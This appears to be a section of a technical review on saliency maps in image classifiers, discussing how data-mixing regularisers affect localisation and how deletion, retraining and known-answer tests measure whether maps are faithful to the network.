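Yun and colleagues give a few example maps and the combined score for class and box as evidence. With ResNet-50, Mixup lowered this score from 49.4% to 49.3% on birds and from 46.3% to 45.8% on ImageNet. With VGG on birds, however, Mixup raised the score from 37.1% to 41.7%, which doesn't fit their statement that Mixup worsens localisation. Another of their illustrations compares maps for Mixup, Cutout and CutMix images, but all of these maps come from one ordinarily trained ResNet-50. They therefore show how such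 a network responds to altered images, not what it would learn by training on them.

Harris and colleagues read the higher total for Mixup as a sign that more early features contribute to its decisions. But a total can fall even as a map covers more area. For example, ten cells with a heat of 1 add up to 10, while twenty cells with a heat of 0.4 add up to only 8. The total also doesn't show whether the heat is on the object.

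Another experiment by Yun and colleagues gives better evidence that CutMix and Mixup differ. They built ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet into two object detectors, then trained them further using boxes drawn by people. Compared with ordinary ImageNet training, CutMix raised the detectors' average precision from 76.7 to 77.6 and from 75.6 to 76.7. Mixup lowered it to 76.6 and 73.9, even though it had improved classification on ImageNet, so better classification alone can't explain the advantage of CutMix. CutMix's features may hold more information about where objects are, but this is only weak evidence of how much of the object the original classifier used.

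### Broad maps, sparse maps and the outline of a duck

Researchers disagree about how large an area a saliency map should highlight. Bertoin and colleagues counted a larger area as progress, while Ismail and colleagues counted a smaller one.

Broad maps are clearly better for locating an object, because the whole object has to be found. They can also be better explanations. If any one of four regions is enough for the network, as in the invented cow example, a map that marks only one leaves out the other three. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the body of a car, which remains a reliable cue in new surroundings, with the highway behind it, which does not. This is a reason to want the heat on the car, but it doesn't require the heat to cover the whole car. A map confined to one wheel would also pass, while a broader map might spread onto the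 road.

Sparse maps are better when the reader wants to know what decided a particular prediction. If a network recognises a species by its beak, a map of the whole bird hides this, while a map of the beak suggests an easy check, which is to cover the beak and see whether the prediction changes. However, a sparse map can leave out evidence that would have been enough by itself. Which map is better therefore depends on what the network does, and a human outline of the object doesn't show that.

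Choe and colleagues prove a related point about class labels. One threshold can separate object from background only if every part of the object indicates the class at least as strongly as every part of the background. Suppose that 1,000 patches in a collection of photographs show water, and 600 of these come from pictures labelled "duck". Another 100 patches show webbed feet, and 40 of these come from duck pictures, the rest from pictures of geese and gulls. A water patch indicates a duck with probability 0.6, and a foot patch with probability 0.4. Even a map that gives every patch its exact probability ranks the water above the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

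Adding different photographs changes these probabilities, but hiding regions at random doesn't. With another 1,000 water patches from pictures without ducks, the probability for water drops to 0.3, and a threshold of 0.35 separates it from the feet. Choe and colleagues recommend collecting such images. They would also make water a less reliable shortcut, much as random backgrounds did in Alavi's experiments.

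Until then, using the water helps a network predict the labels, and an accurate map of the evidence used by a network that does so would score badly against the duck's outline. A map that covered only the duck would look more sensible but would misrepresent the network. In this sense, scoring a map by how well it covers the object judges its appearance.

A map can cover the object well without explaining any classifier. Choe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict object regions directly from the few boxes and outlines in the tuning sets. It averaged 72.3 across the three data sets, compared with 64.5 for class activation maps. They also drew different kinds of map from the same trained classifiers on OpenImages. Class activation mapping scored 60.5, integrated gradients 57.5 and plain input gradients 54.8. These differences come entirely from how the maps were drawn, and they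 are as large as most of the differences between training methods.

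## Do the explanations become more faithful to the model?

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the network used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Comparing the map with a human outline of the object can't show this, so researchers usually remove the regions that the map marks as important and record how the prediction changes. Many regularisers complicate this test because they train the network on images with missing parts, which changes its response to removal even if its maps are no more faithful.

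### Deletion, insertion and retraining

A deletion test needs one network, one image and one map.

1. Rank the patches (or single pixels) by saliency, highest first.
2. Record the network's confidence in the class it predicts for the whole image.
3. Blank the highest-ranked patch and run the network again.
4. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is blank.
5. Average the confidence over all the steps.

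A low average is good because it means the confidence fell early. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a high average is good. Some researchers also delete the lowest-ranked patches first, and the confidence should then stay high for a long time if the map is good.

Remove-and-retrain tests are much slower. Researchers use the original network to compute a saliency map for every training and test image, and blank the same share of top-ranked pixels in each, such as 10%. They train a new network from scratch on the blanked images and measure its accuracy, then repeat the process for larger shares. The maps are considered better if accuracy falls faster as the share grows.

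Retraining makes blanked images familiar to the network, but it also means that the test measures a new network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises birds only by the head, and its map correctly marks the head. A new network trained on headless birds can learn to use the tail instead, so its accuracy barely falls and the correct map looks useless. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, suggest that this explains why remove-and-retrain had earlier ranked input gradients and integrated gradients below random scores. Rong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the shape of the blanked area can also reveal the label.

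### Missingness bias

Deletion and insertion tests have a different problem, because a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel and so treats a black patch as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the errors this causes. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50, and dropped the tokens for the missing patches for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

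For a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer's prediction stayed at "flatworm" in two of the three cases and became "sea slug" in the other. Across many images, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze and carton. With a quarter of the image missing, most of its predictions were unrelated to the original class. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first.

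The bias also distorts maps that are based on occlusion. LIME, a widely used method, repeatedly switches regions of the image on and off and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues drew LIME maps for the ResNet using eight different colours to fill the switched-off regions. The top-ranked regions agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

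They then tried four maps on each network: its own, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. Removing the top-ranked regions changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate for all four, so the test did not distinguish the network's own map from the random one. On the transformer, removing the regions ranked highest by its own map changed its predictions most, and the random map had little effect.

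Occlusion training made the test work for the ResNet. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, its own map did better than the other three. However, the new ResNet is a different network, so its maps don't explain the old one. Developers who deploy a network trained with occlusion don't have this problem, because they can test that network directly.

### Training on the damage that the test inflicts

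Brocki and Chung turn the repair into a training method called feature perturbation augmentation. On ImageNet, they apply it to about half of the training batches. It sets each pixel to zero with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 30%, and expands about 1% of the zeroed pixels into squares up to 10 pixels wide. It chooses the pixels without using a saliency map.

Their fidelity score is the area between two curves that track the class score before the softmax as pixels are removed, one starting with the lowest-ranked pixels and the other with the highest-ranked. A random ranking gets zero. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on Food101 (photographs of 101 kinds of dish) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In a signed map, negative values count as evidence against the class and are ranked last, while an unsigned map ranks pixels by absolute value.

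| Map | Food101, ordinary | Food101, augmented | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 | 14.0 | 59.6 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 22.6 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 34.9 |
| Gradient times pixel value, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 | 8.0 | 47.0 |
| Input gradient, unsigned | 15.5 | 24.8 | 5.6 | 16.9 |

Integrated gradients work better without their signs in ordinary networks, but better with them in the augmented networks. The curves suggest this is because removing pixels that count against a class raised its score in the augmented networks, as it should, but lowered it at once in ordinary networks. The score also dropped at once in networks trained with Random Erasing, so training with one blank rectangle does not seem to prepare a network for scattered blank pixels.

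The score may have risen from 11.6 to 67.7 because the network handled blanked images better, which would make the test more accurate, or because training produced a network whose gradients describe it better. The rise therefore does not show that the maps became six times more faithful. The reversed ranking is the firmer result because comparing two maps on the same network avoids this ambiguity.

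The higher score also does not show that the network uses more of an intact image. After its first step, a deletion test runs the network only on damaged images. Two networks could therefore agree on every intact image and still get very different scores because only one was trained on damaged images.

Feature perturbation augmentation also reduced accuracy, from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101. Random Erasing lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and did not lower it on the other two datasets.

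### Perfect maps with different scores

Even if blank patches confused no network at all, deletion scores would still depend on how a network uses the image. Imagine an image of 16 patches and three models that all begin with a confidence of 0.9:

- Model A relies on one patch, and its confidence drops to zero when that patch goes.
- Model B has four interchangeable patches, and its confidence drops to zero only when the last of them goes.
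- Model C draws equally on all 16 patches and loses a sixteenth of its confidence with each.

Suppose that each model has a perfect saliency map. The deletion test measures the model's confidence 17 times, from no patches removed to all 16. Model A's confidence is 0.9 at the first measurement and zero afterwards, so its average is 0.9/17, or 0.05. Model B's confidence is 0.9 at the first four measurements and zero afterwards, so its average is 3.6/17, or 0.21. Model C averages 0.45 regardless of the order in which the patches are removed.

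| Score | Good if | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest-ranked first | low | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, highest-ranked first | high | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Deletion in random order, on average | – | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Random order minus highest-ranked first | high | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Lowest-ranked first minus highest-ranked first | high | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0 |

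The plain deletion score makes the broader models look worse. Subtracting it from the random-order average puts B ahead of A, but the difference that Brocki and Chung use (last row, here computed with confidence) puts A ahead again. Model C comes closest to what the regularisers aim for, but it gets zero on both corrected scores. This happens even though nothing is wrong with its map, because no ranking can beat a random one when every patch matters equally.

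This weakens one result for saliency-guided training. Ismail and colleagues found that, with this training, accuracy on handwritten digits fell faster when they removed the highest-scoring pixels. But their method also trains the network to do without low-scoring pixels, which should make it more like model A. Accuracy would then fall faster even if the maps were no more faithful than before. The comprehensiveness measure that Hong and colleagues used for ALIGN has the same bias, since model A loses all of its confidence when the top patch is removed and model B loses none.

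### Mixed images and explanation scores

Networks trained on mixed images differ from ordinary ones in how well they withstand occlusion, so plain deletion scores can't be used to rank them. In *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, Won and colleagues (2023) devised a variant, Inter-Model Deletion, to reduce the influence of this robustness. They also measured how well the saliency maps agreed with human judgement and counted the human-recognisable concepts in each network.

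They found that several kinds of mixing made explanations worse, especially CutMix and SaliencyMix, a version of CutMix that pastes in a salient patch. Mixing the labels, as distinct from the images, caused much of the decline.

The area rule for labels may be the reason. In Oh and Yun's theory, CutMix makes a network weight every patch equally, as model C does. If real networks move towards equal weighting, their explanation scores could fall even though their maps describe them correctly. A correction for occlusion robustness may not remove this effect. The maps would still be of little use to someone who wants to know what decided a prediction, because they would not highlight any part of the image over the rest.

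*SaliencyMix* (2020), which introduced that method, gives a more favourable account. It shows class activation maps from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and states that its own network focuses most precisely on the object. The maps are examples without a score, and they show how well the map fits the object, so they are not evidence of faithfulness to the model.

A more direct disagreement comes from Wang, Liu and Huang (2024), in *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI*. They report that CutMix and PuzzleMix, a related method, improve explanations. They trained classifiers on cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which return predictions but give no access to the network inside. A separate ResNet therefore drew the saliency maps. Wang and colleagues used the maps to mask 1,000 test images, and measured the relative change in each service's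 prediction:

$$\delta=\left|\frac{f(x_{\mathrm{masked}})-f(x)}{f(x)}\right|$$

If the confidence is 0.8 for the whole image and 0.6 for the masked one, the relative change is 0.25. A small change is considered good because it suggests that the map kept what mattered. The changes were smaller after training with either kind of mixing.

But if a network tolerates missing regions, its output will change little when an image is masked, whichever map is used, and CutMix produced such networks in Chun and colleagues' tests. Masking the images with random maps as well would have shown how much of the improvement came from this tolerance. The maps also explain the ResNet used to generate them, which may not rely on the same evidence as the cloud services.

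The classifiers also differed in recall, which for Google's service was 41% without mixing and 82% with CutMix. Wang and colleagues also describe mixing their test images, and if they did so, the three conditions were not tested on the same photographs. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the decline that Won and colleagues found.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble if they know in advance which inputs determine the label. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) used synthetic genomic data and compared the networks' maps with the known answers. Networks that generalised well did not necessarily have good maps. Labelson and colleagues conclude that test performance is not enough to decide which network to interpret.

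A related paper, *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, proposes choosing networks by their validation performance and by how consistently the same features appear as important across many maps. Consistency is easier to measure than correctness because the right answers don't have to be known. But it is a weaker requirement, since maps that marked the same position in every sequence would be perfectly consistent even if that position were irrelevant.

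DNA sequences are very different from photographs, so these results don't show how often the two qualities diverge in image networks. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tests saliency maps on image networks in which some pixels are known to have no influence on a given output. It arranges several images in a grid and gives each one its own classification head, which receives no information from the other images. If a map for one head puts saliency on another image, that saliency is wrong. The test doesn't blank out any pixels, so missingness bias can't arise. However, it detects only saliency on the wrong image, so a map could pass while ranking the pixels of the right image badly.

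### Maps made to order

The penalties that write a saliency map into the training loss assume that the map can change only if the network's use of the image changes. For class activation maps this is false, and a small construction proves it. Take a network whose last feature maps have 4 × 4 cells, and add two feature maps that are the same for every image. The first has 16 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second has 1 in every cell. Both average 1, so with class weights of $+w$ and $-w$ they cancel in the score but not in the map:

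$$\Delta S^c=w-w=0,\qquad \Delta M^c_{ij}=\begin{cases}15w&\text{in the top left cell}\\-w&\text{in all other cells}\end{cases}$$

Every prediction stays exactly the same. If $w$ is large enough, every map peaks in the top left corner, which has no special role in the decision.

The change would barely affect an average deletion score. Suppose that model A has such a map and that its one important patch lies outside the corner. The other cells keep their order, so the corner is covered first and the important patch second. The score rises from 0.05 to 0.11, still far better than the 0.45 for a random order. Covering only the corner would immediately show that the map is wrong there, because the model's confidence would not change.

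Training can find solutions of this kind by itself. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) fine-tuned ImageNet networks with a loss term that rewarded altered saliency maps. The maps changed radically, including on validation images, while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Using a second saliency method was not a reliable check, because the manipulation often carried over to methods that the loss did not target.

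A low map penalty at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that the network has stopped using the penalised region. The map can mislead without anyone intending it, because training lowers the penalty by whatever route is easiest, and rearranging the map may be easier than learning new evidence. GradMask may be an example, since it produced the best maps in the X-ray view task but its diagnoses were at chance level. Ponnock found a similar gap between attention and robustness in the dose test.

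A map can also change while the network stays the same. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues) describes attribution maps as fragile, because small adversarial changes to the image can alter them. Several training methods smooth the gradient to prevent this, which makes maps more stable. But stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since the corner map would be very stable.

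Training that changes the pixels is harder to satisfy by merely rearranging the saliency map than training that penalises the map. In the method from Heo, Piratla and colleagues, the network has to give the right answer while the marked pixels change. Rearranging the map does not lower this loss, so the predictions themselves have to become less sensitive to those pixels, at least for the kinds of change that training includes.
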